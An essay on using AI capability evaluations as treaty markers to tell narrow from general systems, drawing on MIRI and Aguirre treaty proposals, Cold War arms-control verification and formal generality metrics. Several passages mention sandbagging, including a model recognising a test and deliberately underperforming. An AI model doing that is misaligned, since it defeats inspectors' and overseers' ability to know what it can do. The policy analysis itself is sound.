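# Capability test results as treaty markers for telling narrow AI systems from general ones

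## The line between narrow and general AI, and why a treaty would need it

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system performs well only on a limited set of related tasks, such as playing board games or reading X-rays. A general system performs well across many unrelated tasks, including some its developers never had in mind. Some proposals for an international AI treaty would restrict general systems and leave narrow ones largely alone. No state has signed such a treaty. If states did, inspectors would have to sort permitted systems from prohibited ones, often in a rival government's laboratories, using evidence that both governments accept. A system's test results are one possible form of that evidence.

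Suppose an inspector finds two systems in a biology laboratory. One is RFdiffusion, a program from the University of Washington that only generates the shapes of new proteins. The other is a general assistant that can answer questions and write software, but the laboratory's staff say they use it only to design proteins.

That story is now plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) showed the company's general-purpose models designing proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their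 target, compared with the 19% reported in RFdiffusion's original paper. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. On MotifBench, a computer test of building a protein around a given structural feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but an unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7% to RFdiffusion's 27.8%.

An inspector therefore could not use a protein-design score to tell the two systems apart. They differ in what else the assistant can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for another model in the assistant's family, lists new records in mathematics and science tests and a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. RFdiffusion could not attempt any of these tests.

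### What a set of tests can show

MotifBench and ExploitBench are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A capability evaluation, which may use one benchmark or many, measures what a system can do rather than what it tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into networks. Testers often want safeguards turned off for these evaluations, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested an earlier OpenAI model before its release in June 2026, OpenAI disabled the filters that normally block hazardous biological questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that the model beat every previously tested model on three of four knowledge benchmarks. The model also reproduced published biological AI tools,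 so a laboratory with a good enough general system can use it to make narrow ones.

An evaluation profile is the set of a system's scores across many domains. RFdiffusion's profile would show strength in one domain and none elsewhere, while the assistant's would show strength in almost every domain. A generality metric, a formula for how evenly ability is spread, could summarize the profile. To matter in law, the profile would have to work as a treaty marker, a feature that rival states can check and agree to treat as showing which side of a legal line a system is on. Arms-control treaties have long used visible features of aircraft and missiles as markers.

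RFdiffusion and GPT-6 are easy to tell apart, but GPT-4b micro is harder to classify. OpenAI built it for protein engineering by taking a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, a general assistant, and training it further on protein data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes prompts of up to 64,000 tokens (the small units in which such models read data) and gains from scale like those of ordinary language models. An inspector would need tests to determine how much of the general ability survived the retraining, and could still raise a false alarm about a permitted system, which might set a laboratory's medical work back by years, or miss a prohibited one.

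Misses, where a general system is classified as narrow, are the harder error to rule out. If a system passes a law exam, repairs software and plans a chemistry experiment, it is general, but failing all three is much weaker evidence that it is narrow. The system may lack the ability, or the testers may not have elicited it well. Elicitation is the work of getting a system to show its full ability in a test, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what the test showed and what better elicitation would have shown. This work includes building a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions or helper models. Low scores can also come from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, whether arranged by the developer or chosen by the model. Finally, no set of tests covers every task, so an inspector who certifies a system as narrow is also making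 a claim about tasks that nobody tested.

### Two proposals that depend on the line

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute danger comes from AI systems that combine high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is expert at its task but also narrow. A system with all three properties could replace people outright, and Aguirre argues that nobody could reliably control one that exceeded human ability.

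Aguirre turns this into graded rules. A system strong in one property would face no requirements before training. Developers would have to register a system strong in two, and get government approval of a safety plan before training one strong in all three. They could not build any system above a fixed amount of computation. Makers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would also be liable for any harm, without proof of fault. They could avoid this liability rule by showing that a system is narrow, which Aguirre defines as "having a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" for which its makers specifically designed and trained it. The developer would argue for the exemption in writing, and an agency or accredited auditor would approve it using standards that industry groups, non-profits and governments have yet to write.

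A treaty would need those missing standards because Aguirre treats the categories as points on a continuous spectrum, so someone has to choose where to divide it. One of the essay's own examples, MuZero, is hard to place. Aguirre lists this DeepMind program, which learned chess, Go, shogi and dozens of video games, as strong in generality, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Although the method is general, an inspector who tested any one of the networks would find a program that plays one game.

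Training objectives are no better a guide to whether a system is narrow. Developers first train language models on what sounds like a single task, predicting text, but Aguirre points out that doing this well takes so many different skills that the training produces a general system. On this account, a narrow system has a predictable scope, while a general one picks up abilities that its trainers did not intend or foresee. If that is right, a developer can describe a model's purpose honestly and still misjudge its abilities.

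Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* (2025) suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably sit in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. A treaty that used breadth as its only marker would miss that system. Inspectors would need dangerous-capability evaluations alongside any measure of generality.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods, has drafted treaty articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement's rules are based on compute thresholds, which are legal limits set by the amount of computation used to train a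 model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step.

| Amount of training | Rule under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

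Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. In the monitored band, developers would hand over their training code and data for review and could use only approved techniques. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model at stages during training and halt the run if it saw worrying capabilities.

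The exemptions bring back the distinction between narrow and general AI. Article IV lets the technical body authorise carveouts for "activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", and for anything else its director-general deems safe. Runs under a carveout may exceed even the 10²⁴ limit if they are supervised, and either the United States or China can veto a carveout. Article VIII, which restricts research, permits and encourages "application-specific AI research and development that does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include drug discovery, materials science and "robotics for specific tasks".

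Article IV names activities and Article VIII names an effect on general ability, but neither specifies a measurement. A state could apply for a carveout to train a very large medical model, and the compute count would not show whether the model could also write cyberattacks. The draft provides for testing new models, but MIRI's *Summary* says those tests are for updating the compute thresholds. Nothing in these articles would stop the technical body from running a broad set of tests on copies of a supposedly medical model saved during training, but the draft has no rule for interpreting the results.

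### Why the drafters reach for compute first

Compute has practical advantages that test scores lack. Auditors can count it, and Aguirre compares large amounts of it to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips, so governments know where to look. Compute is also knowable before training. Scher and colleagues write in their notes to Article IV that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". They settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and they want to stop dangerous systems before anyone makes them. European Union law also uses a compute threshold for general-purpose models.

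Compute measures what goes into a model, though, and Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The capability that a given amount of compute can produce also keeps changing. The MIRI drafters rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. If that rate held, after *t* years a model trained at a limit of *L* would match one that needs *L* × 3ᵗ today. Scher and colleagues note that the openly available language models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above the strict threshold. At that rate, developers could match either model with less than 10²⁴ FLOP within about eighteen months. An ability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP now would require less than 10²², where nobody monitors anything, in a little over four years.

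Progress can also come in jumps. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. In response, the drafters would ban research into better algorithms and let the technical body lower the thresholds. The ban is far more intrusive than counting chips, and lowering the thresholds works only if the body notices the progress in time.

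Developers can also let a system use more computation on each task after training, which is called test-time compute. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model probably used between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The upper figure is as large as a whole training run at the level where MIRI's monitoring would begin, but MIRI's thresholds count only training. The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" also leaves out methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, so a better scaffold could raise a model's ability without any new training to report. Aguirre proposes capping both training, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and running speed, at 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

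That training cap is a thousand times MIRI's, although both proposals aim to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre set his cap above any system that then existed, while Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms. Both choices are defensible, and the gap between them shows that compute is only loosely tied to danger. Aguirre accepts that algorithmic progress could make compute largely irrelevant and force regulators to use capability or risk instead.

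A capability marker is attractive because it measures what a model can do, which is what the drafters care about. It would reflect improvements from better algorithms, provided that the tests revealed them, and it could distinguish a huge medical model from a small general one. Its serious drawback is that testing can't begin until a model is at least partly built, and Aguirre warns that building systems first and judging their safety afterwards is "a dangerous road". Capability tests are therefore a poor replacement for a training limit. They are better suited to the exemptions, where governments have already agreed to allow a large training run and need to know whether the resulting model stayed within its stated field.

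An experiment could test whether capability profiles can separate narrow AI systems from general ones. A rival state's testers would receive a mix of narrow models and general models trained to look narrow, and the experiment would count how many of each they misclassified. The testers would also verify for themselves that these were the models the developers actually use. Developers would then have a few months to improve the cleared models with further training, better scaffolds and more test-time compute before the testers tested them again. A profile could serve as a treaty marker only if the rival could check it, the disguised models failed to pass as narrow, and the second round still classified the cleared models as narrow.

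## What arms control requires of an observable difference

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar sorting problem with aircraft in the 1970s. An airframe that can carry nuclear bombs across an ocean can also carry fuel or hunt submarines, so they needed a rule that would exempt real tankers but not disguised bombers. They included one in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty never entered into force, because Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both governments broadly kept to its limits for several years.

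### The bomber rule

SALT II set a ceiling of 2,400 on each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers combined, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type counted towards the ceiling, whatever its stated purpose, unless it had "functionally related observable differences". These were visible features showing that the aircraft could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to verify them by national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Each side also promised not to conceal anything in a way that would impede verification.

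The treaty applied this rule to 31 Soviet Myasishchev aircraft, known in the West as Bisons. The Soviet Union used these 31 as tankers, but other Bisons were bombers, and it agreed to give all 31 functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The text does not specify the changes, but it does rule some out. Painting "tanker" on the fuselage would be visible but would not prevent the aircraft from dropping bombs. Filling the bomb bay with permanent fuel tanks would prevent that, but it would satisfy the rule only if the other side could see the change from outside.

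Conversions followed the same logic. A state could remove a converted bomber from the count only if the aircraft had functionally related differences. An aircraft converted into a counted type became subject to the limits as soon as it left the conversion workshop.

Negotiators accepted a weaker marker for the B-52. Bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km fell under a tighter ceiling of 1,320, which they shared with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. In June 1979 the United States declared 1,046 launchers for these multiple-warhead missiles and 573 heavy bombers, of which only three were equipped for the cruise missiles. If all 573 had counted because they looked like those three, the American total would have been 1,619, about 300 over the ceiling. The treaty therefore let bombers of existing types stay outside the tighter limit if they had an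 "externally observable" difference from the cruise-missile carriers, even one that did not affect what the aircraft could do. The Soviet Union could then identify the declared carriers, but could not confirm from the difference that the other B-52s were unable to carry cruise missiles. The risk was bearable because a misclassified B-52 still counted as a heavy bomber under the main ceiling.

START, the arms-reduction treaty the two countries signed in 1991, allowed a broader range of evidence. It defined "distinguishable" as different on the basis of "the totality of functional and external differences" that national technical means could observe. If the inspecting side found those observations inconclusive, differences visible during an inspection could decide the question. An AI system's evaluation profile is closer to START's totality of differences than to SALT II's single distinguishing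 feature.

START also put the burden of proof on the owner in doubtful cases. A bomber with a wing and body area above 310 square metres counted as a heavy bomber unless its owner could satisfy the other side that it had neither long-range nuclear cruise missiles nor a range above 8,000 km. The treaty defined range as the distance flown without refuelling, with full tanks and a 7,500 kg load, on the most fuel-efficient flight path. An AI treaty could do the same by presuming that any model above a certain size is general and fixing the conditions under which its developer may try to prove otherwise.

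### When tests decided what a weapon was

A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile carries. SALT II therefore relied on flight tests, which the other side could track. If a state had flight-tested a missile type with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile. This rule applied even if the state had also tested the type with a single warhead, as the Soviet Union had with its RS-18.

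The drafters anticipated that a state might try to practise without leaving a record. They capped the number of warheads on existing missile types at the highest number already tested, and limited the release manoeuvres a missile could make during a test, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released". A state could not make ten aiming manoeuvres in a test and claim it had tested only six warheads. Neither side could encrypt the data its missiles radioed back during tests if doing so impeded verification.

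Cruise missiles had a different rule, which is the better model for AI because passing a test shows that a system has a capability, but failing does not rule it out. One flight beyond 600 km proved that a missile type had a range over 600 km. A series of shorter flights did not prove that it lacked that range, because the treaty defined range as the distance a missile could cover before it ran out of fuel. A shorter-range type also had to look different from the longer-range ones.

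The 1990s dispute over missile defence centred on the difference between demonstrated capability, which a system has shown in tests, and inherent capability, which it has whether or not anyone has tested it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against strategic missiles, the long-range weapons that the superpowers aimed at each other. It allowed "theatre" defences against shorter-range missiles, but gave no figure for the boundary between the two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), Russia worried that the United States might use its theatre defences against Russian strategic missiles.

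In their *Russia-United States Joint Statement Concerning the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1997), Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin restricted both what theatre defences could do and how they were tested. The defences were not to pose a realistic threat to the other side's strategic forces, and neither side was to test them to give them that capability. In September 1997 negotiators turned these principles into numerical limits in two agreed statements.

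| | Slower theatre defences | Faster theatre defences |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s |
| Maximum speed of test targets | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Maximum range of test targets | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Space-based interceptors | Not in this category | Prohibited |
| Status under the ABM Treaty | Compliant if tests stay within the limits | Each state judges its own systems |

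The target limits kept the tests well short of a strategic missile's performance. By a textbook calculation that ignores air resistance, a missile needs about 5 km/s to fly 3,500 km and about 7 km/s to fly 10,000 km. The cap on interceptor speed partly addressed Russia's worry about inherent capability, since a faster interceptor can reach more targets. But even this cap referred to "maximum demonstrated velocities", according to the State Department's fact sheet, *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997).

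There is a good case for relying on demonstrated performance. Rivals can observe a test, whereas they can dispute estimates of untested performance indefinitely, and commanders hesitate to depend on a weapon that has never worked. But an interceptor with enough speed and good tracking data might hit a strategic warhead on its first attempt. The negotiators never settled the question for faster interceptors, where it mattered most, and left each government to judge its own. Some Americans objected to any limits. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* complained that limits would make the faster defences less capable and more expensive.

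The agreed statements never entered into force. *Second Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997), a fact sheet, explains that both depended on a memorandum naming the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, the Clinton administration never submitted that memorandum to the Senate. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The two statements are therefore evidence that rivals can agree on a numerical line based on tests, but not that such a line works in practice.

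### The Backfire bomber

The Tupolev Tu-22M, a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire, was a borderline case in SALT II. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a 1979–80 case study by the US Air Force colonel Croker, traces five years of argument about it. American intelligence agencies agreed that it had at least a marginal ability to reach the United States without refuelling, probably on a one-way flight ending in a third country. But the Central Intelligence Agency's estimate of its range was well below the Defense Intelligence Agency's. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) reported that recent studies put the range anywhere between 3,500 and 6,000 miles.

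The two camps applied different tests to the Backfire bomber, so better data would not have ended the argument. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count it because it could reach the United States. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that the Soviet Union had deployed it for attacks on Europe and on ships. Officials in the Defense Secretary's office considered it "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber".

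Aerial refuelling could have given the Backfire intercontinental range without any change to its engines or wings. It already had a refuelling probe, and the Heritage Foundation argued that enough tankers would make the dispute about its range irrelevant. American negotiators nevertheless used unrefuelled performance in their initial estimates. Croker explains that American bombers depended heavily on refuelling and that Washington wanted to keep its tankers out of the talks. The negotiators therefore chose the conditions for measuring the Backfire's range partly for bargaining reasons.

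Tankers also exposed a gap in the bomber rule. The Heritage Foundation counted 45 to 50 Bisons that the Soviet Union had converted for refuelling. A Bison tanker could satisfy SALT II if it demonstrably could not drop bombs, and still extend the range of a Backfire, which did not count as a heavy bomber either. Because the rule applied to each aircraft separately, it did not cover what two exempt aircraft could do together. The same problem would arise if inspectors cleared a model as narrow and its developer then connected it to tools or other models.

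Carter and Brezhnev settled the matter outside the treaty text. Brezhnev handed over a written statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to give the Backfire intercontinental reach, "including by in-flight refueling", and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had doubted that the United States could verify a ban on upgrades to the aircraft's range or payload. The Defense Department thought adding extra fuel tanks would be fairly quick and easy. Vance was more confident that American sensors would detect Backfires operating with tankers. When the White House later told the Senate that any significant upgrade would violate the Soviet assurances, Moscow replied that American interpretations did not bind it.

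### Why some technologies are easier to control

Political scientists have since tried to explain why states managed to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), attribute much of the difference to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on physical appearance, on whether military and civilian versions are developed and deployed separately, and on how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is used, the more secrets unrelated to the treaty an inspector may learn.

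Long-range missiles became easier to control as they became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. Two years later, talks on freezing missile numbers failed after the United States demanded inspections of both programmes. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets still flew from well-known surface pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, a change that Vaynman and Volpe attribute mainly to the growing difference between the rockets rather than to better satellites.

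By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both militaries and businesses used spacecraft widely. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, but states accept intrusive inspections of it. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about either.

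The pair examined 29 cases and judged that 23 strongly supported their theory. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same two people devised the categories and assigned the cases to them. Only five cases fell in what they call the "dead zone", where low distinguishability combines with high integration. Four of those produced no agreement, and the fifth produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

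Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, but their forecast concerns the line between military and civilian AI. A treaty on general systems would draw a different line, based on what a model can do rather than who uses it. Testers can measure a model's breadth without knowing whether its owner is an army or a hospital. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), which applies the theory to large AI models, suggests that highly specialized models may be easier to tell apart, while general ones are easy to switch from civilian to military work. The forecast about distinguishability therefore does not directly apply to the line between narrow and general AI, but the problem of integration does, since examining a general model could expose both trade and military secrets.

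### Five criteria for a treaty marker

The treaties do not list what makes a good marker, but their successes and failures suggest five criteria.

1. The marker is linked to function. It bears on whether a system can do the restricted thing, as a missing bomb bay does and a painted label does not.
2. A rival can check it, either with its own sensors or through an inspection that it has the right to demand. Brezhnev's assurance that he did not intend to extend the Backfire's range fails here.
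3. It is hard to fake. SALT II's limits on release manoeuvres and encryption were attempts to secure this for flight tests.
4. Reversing it is slow, or at least visible. A bomber has to enter a workshop and come out again, whereas a Backfire needed only a tanker.
5. What it reveals is tolerable to the state under inspection. Otherwise that state will refuse the check, however accurate it is.

These criteria can conflict, and states have sometimes accepted fewer than all five. The B-52's external marker was weak on the first criterion, but it was easy to check and revealed almost nothing. How much doubt to accept is a political choice, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues from the history of nuclear test bans.

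Software makes the first criterion easier to meet in one respect. SALT II's observers had to infer what an aircraft could do from its shape, because the other side would never have let them fly it. Testers with access to an AI model can run it directly on thousands of tasks, and a result from one copy holds for every identical copy used in the same way. But low scores alone are weaker evidence of inability than a missing bomb bay, because a general assistant that scores badly on law might improve with better elicitation. RFdiffusion comes closer to the bomber standard because it cannot answer a legal question at all.

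Checking is harder because narrow and general models are both files on similar computers, which a satellite can't tell apart. The on-site inspection that START kept for inconclusive cases, or a remote substitute, would have to become the normal method. Inspectors would also need to know that the file they tested is the one in use. Hickey doubts that they could confirm which model a weapon is running, because its owner can easily change the software.

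Tests also reveal less about AI models than about missiles. A missile launch is a large public event, and a country that avoids testing a missile ends up with a less reliable one. An AI developer can test a model in private as often as it likes, so a treaty that counted only abilities shown in official tests would give the developer a reason to hide the rest. An untested ability may also work the first time someone needs it. Unlike a missile, a model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

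Software differs most from airframes on the fourth criterion. An engineer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or allow it more test-time compute without changing anything a satellite could see. A violation discovered late is also harder to correct if the model has been copied. The parties to SALT II could dismantle a bomber that broke the rules, but a state that finds a prohibited model may never know whether every copy is gone.

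## Formal measures of generality

An inspector with a system's full evaluation profile still needs a rule for deciding whether the system is narrow or general. GPT-4b micro, OpenAI's retrained protein model, might retain some legal knowledge but have lost most of its programming ability, and one government could call it narrow while another called it general. A generality metric would let them settle the question by calculation, provided they had first agreed on the tasks, the weights and the scale of difficulty. Researchers have proposed several metrics and scoring schemes, mostly to track progress in AI. Using them in a treaty would be harder because one of the parties may want a wrong result.

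### Success up to a level of difficulty

A pocket calculator that fails at multiplications too long for its display is still general at multiplying, but one that could multiply only even numbers would not be. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) used this comparison to argue that a system is narrow if it fails easy tasks, not if it fails only hard ones. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a metric that can score a system without comparing it to others.

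The metric needs tasks sorted by difficulty, *h*, a number that starts at zero. At each difficulty, ψ(*h*) is the share of tasks the system solves, between 0 and 1. Plotted against *h*, these shares form a curve that for most systems falls from left to right. Four quantities describe it, with every integral running from zero upwards:

- Capability, Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*, is the area under the curve.
- The moment, M = ∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h*, is the same area with each success weighted by its difficulty.
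- Spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²), measures how far the successes stray from the easy end.
- Generality is 1/S.

A simple example illustrates the formula for spread. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 6 and nothing beyond has Ψ = 6. Its average solved task has difficulty 3, so M = 6 × 3 = 18 and 2M − Ψ² = 36 − 36 = 0, which means spread is zero and generality is infinite. If the system instead missed some easy tasks and solved the same number of harder ones, Ψ would stay at 6, but M and the spread would both rise.

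A perfectly general system that solves one task also solves every easier task, so a modest sample of tests predicts its results on untested tasks. This prediction fails for systems of low generality. That is a problem for a treaty, because inspectors would be certifying narrow systems, whose untested abilities are the hardest to infer from test results.

Spread also has the same units as difficulty, so doubling every number on the difficulty scale halves generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore provide a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1, where 0 means that success does not depend on difficulty. As printed, its formula takes the square root of a negative number whenever a system does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so a treaty annex would have to specify that users calculate the size first and then attach the sign.

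### People and programs on letter puzzles

The 2021 study applied the metric to the results of 48 people and 12 computer programs on 35 letter-series puzzles, in which the solver predicts the next letter of a sequence or fills in a missing one. The study measured difficulty with Levin's Kt, which combines the length of the shortest program able to produce a sequence with the time that program takes to run, so difficulty did not depend on who took the test.

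People were usually more general than the programs. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions, repdiff and alternate, had high capability scores of between 11 and 12 but were less general than most people. They solved some hard series that followed the pattern they were built for and missed easy series that followed another. MagicHaskeller, a system that writes short programs from examples and was not designed for these puzzles, scored near the middle of the human range on both capability and generality. Programs that gave the same letter every time had low generality, except the one that always answered "a", which did better because "a" was the right answer to a few easy puzzles.

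The metric thus identified two specialists from their answers alone, which is what an inspector would want. But it measures generality only across the tasks on the test. This test covered only letter puzzles, and a program could be perfectly general at those and useless at anything else. In another experiment in the same paper, simple trial-and-error learning programs, which nobody would restrict by treaty, scored as more general than people of similar capability.

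The difficulty scale can also change the ranking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species, using two reasonable ratings of how difficult each flower is to classify. When they rated a flower as difficult if its nearest neighbours in the data belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they rated difficulty by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, a different kind of program.

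### Three invented systems

Letter puzzles and irises are very different from what a treaty would cover, so the examples below apply the formula to three imaginary systems that are simpler and more clear-cut. Neither the systems nor the arithmetic comes from the 2021 paper. Suppose a test covers ten domains equally, with tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10.

Of three hypothetical systems tested in ten domains, the specialist solves every task in one domain and none in the others. The near-complete generalist solves every task in nine domains and none in the tenth. The weak system solves every task up to difficulty 1 in all ten domains and nothing harder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described the large language models of their day much like the third system, as "reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks".

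| System | ψ(*h*) | Capability Ψ | Moment M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.1 from 0 to 10 | 1 | 5 | √(10 − 1) = 3 | 0.33 |
| Near-complete generalist | 0.9 from 0 to 10 | 9 | 45 | √(90 − 81) = 3 | 0.33 |
| Weak system | 1 from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | √(1 − 1) = 0 | Infinite |

The system that treaty drafters would most want to permit and the one they would most want to restrict have the same generality, because a flat curve at height *c* has a spread of 10√(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is the same for *c* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9. Normalising does not help, because every flat curve has a normalised generality of 0. The 2018 version of the metric, which adds up the variance of a system's results at each difficulty, also gives them equal scores. The weakest of the three systems gets the highest possible score. A treaty that restricted high generality alone would therefore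 ban the weakest system and permit the near-complete generalist.

Capability and spread are better read together, as the 2021 paper recommends. The pairs are (1, 3), (9, 3) and (1, 0), so each of the three systems has a different one. But the specialist has the same pair as a system that solves a random tenth of the tasks in every domain, because both have a flat curve at 0.1. Those two are very different for a treaty, because the second system is broad but unreliable, and better elicitation might bring it close to the generalist. The metric does not show this difference because it pools all the domains into one curve, and the legal question is about the domains.

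### Choosing the tasks and the scale

If testers examine the specialist only in its own domain, it solves every task from difficulty 0 to 10. Then Ψ = 10, M = 50 and S = √(100 − 100) = 0, so it looks perfectly general and more capable than the near-complete generalist. A state that wanted to shut down a rival's protein program could argue for a test with only protein tasks, and the formula would then misclassify a narrow system as general.

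A state that wanted to hide a general system would do better to manipulate the difficulty scale. Suppose a fourth invented system solves everything up to difficulty 9 in all domains, with Ψ = 9 and S = 0, and negotiators reclassify the tasks it fails, a tenth of the total, as the easiest on the test. The system now fails tasks of difficulty 0 to 1 and solves everything from 1 to 10. Ψ is still 9, but M rises from 40.5 to 49.5 and S from 0 to √18, about 4.2, which makes the system look less general than the specialist.

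A negotiator could plausibly propose a treaty scale that defines difficulty by human performance. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, point out that some tasks are easy for people but hard for AI systems, and they want tests to include them. The scale would rate these tasks as easy, and failing easy tasks lowers a system's generality score the most.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to derive difficulty from the task itself, for example from the number of items to remember or the amount of distortion in an image. They also recommend a range of difficulty wide enough that every system succeeds at the easiest level and fails at the hardest. Both would make manipulation harder. But a treaty test would need a single scale covering protein design, contract law and hacking, and nobody has one that is derived from the tasks themselves. The usual substitute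 is to call a task difficult if most systems fail it, so the scale depends on which systems the parties choose to include.

### A later formula that reverses the ranking

Someone drafting a treaty might hope to cite "generality" as a settled scientific quantity. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They too define generality as 1/S, and a footnote describes their formulation as following the 2021 relation between generality and spread. Their spread is different, though:

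S² = ∫(*h* − *h̄*)²ψ(*h*) d*h*

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. The paper does not apply this formula to the invented systems, but doing so gives an integral of 0.1 × 83.3 = 8.33 for the specialist, so S is about 2.9. For the near-complete generalist the integral is 0.9 × 83.3 = 75, so S is about 8.7. For the weak system it is 0.083, so S is about 0.3. Generality is 1/S, so the near-complete generalist ranks last, well below the specialist. A system that solved every task on the test would rank even lower, with S at about 9.1, whereas the 2021 formula makes it perfectly general.

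The formula adds up squared distances over all successes without dividing by Ψ, so it penalises a system simply for succeeding more often. Dividing by Ψ would restore the tie between the specialist and the generalist, at about 2.9 each. It would not fix the result for the perfect system, whose successes would still lie further from their own average than the weak system's do.

Dhar and colleagues also define generality more simply, as the system's expected score over a chosen distribution of tasks. If all ten domains and all difficulties count equally, the specialist gets 0.1, the near-complete generalist 0.9 and the weak system 0.1. This measure at least ranks the generalist highest, though it gives the same score to great depth in one domain and slight ability in all of them. The people who choose the distribution can also largely determine the scores. If nine tasks in ten came from the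 specialist's domain, the specialist would score 0.9.

A treaty would need to state its formula for generality in full and include worked examples. If it used only the word "generality", two governments could derive opposite rankings from the same test results, and each could cite a published paper in support.

### A common factor across many systems

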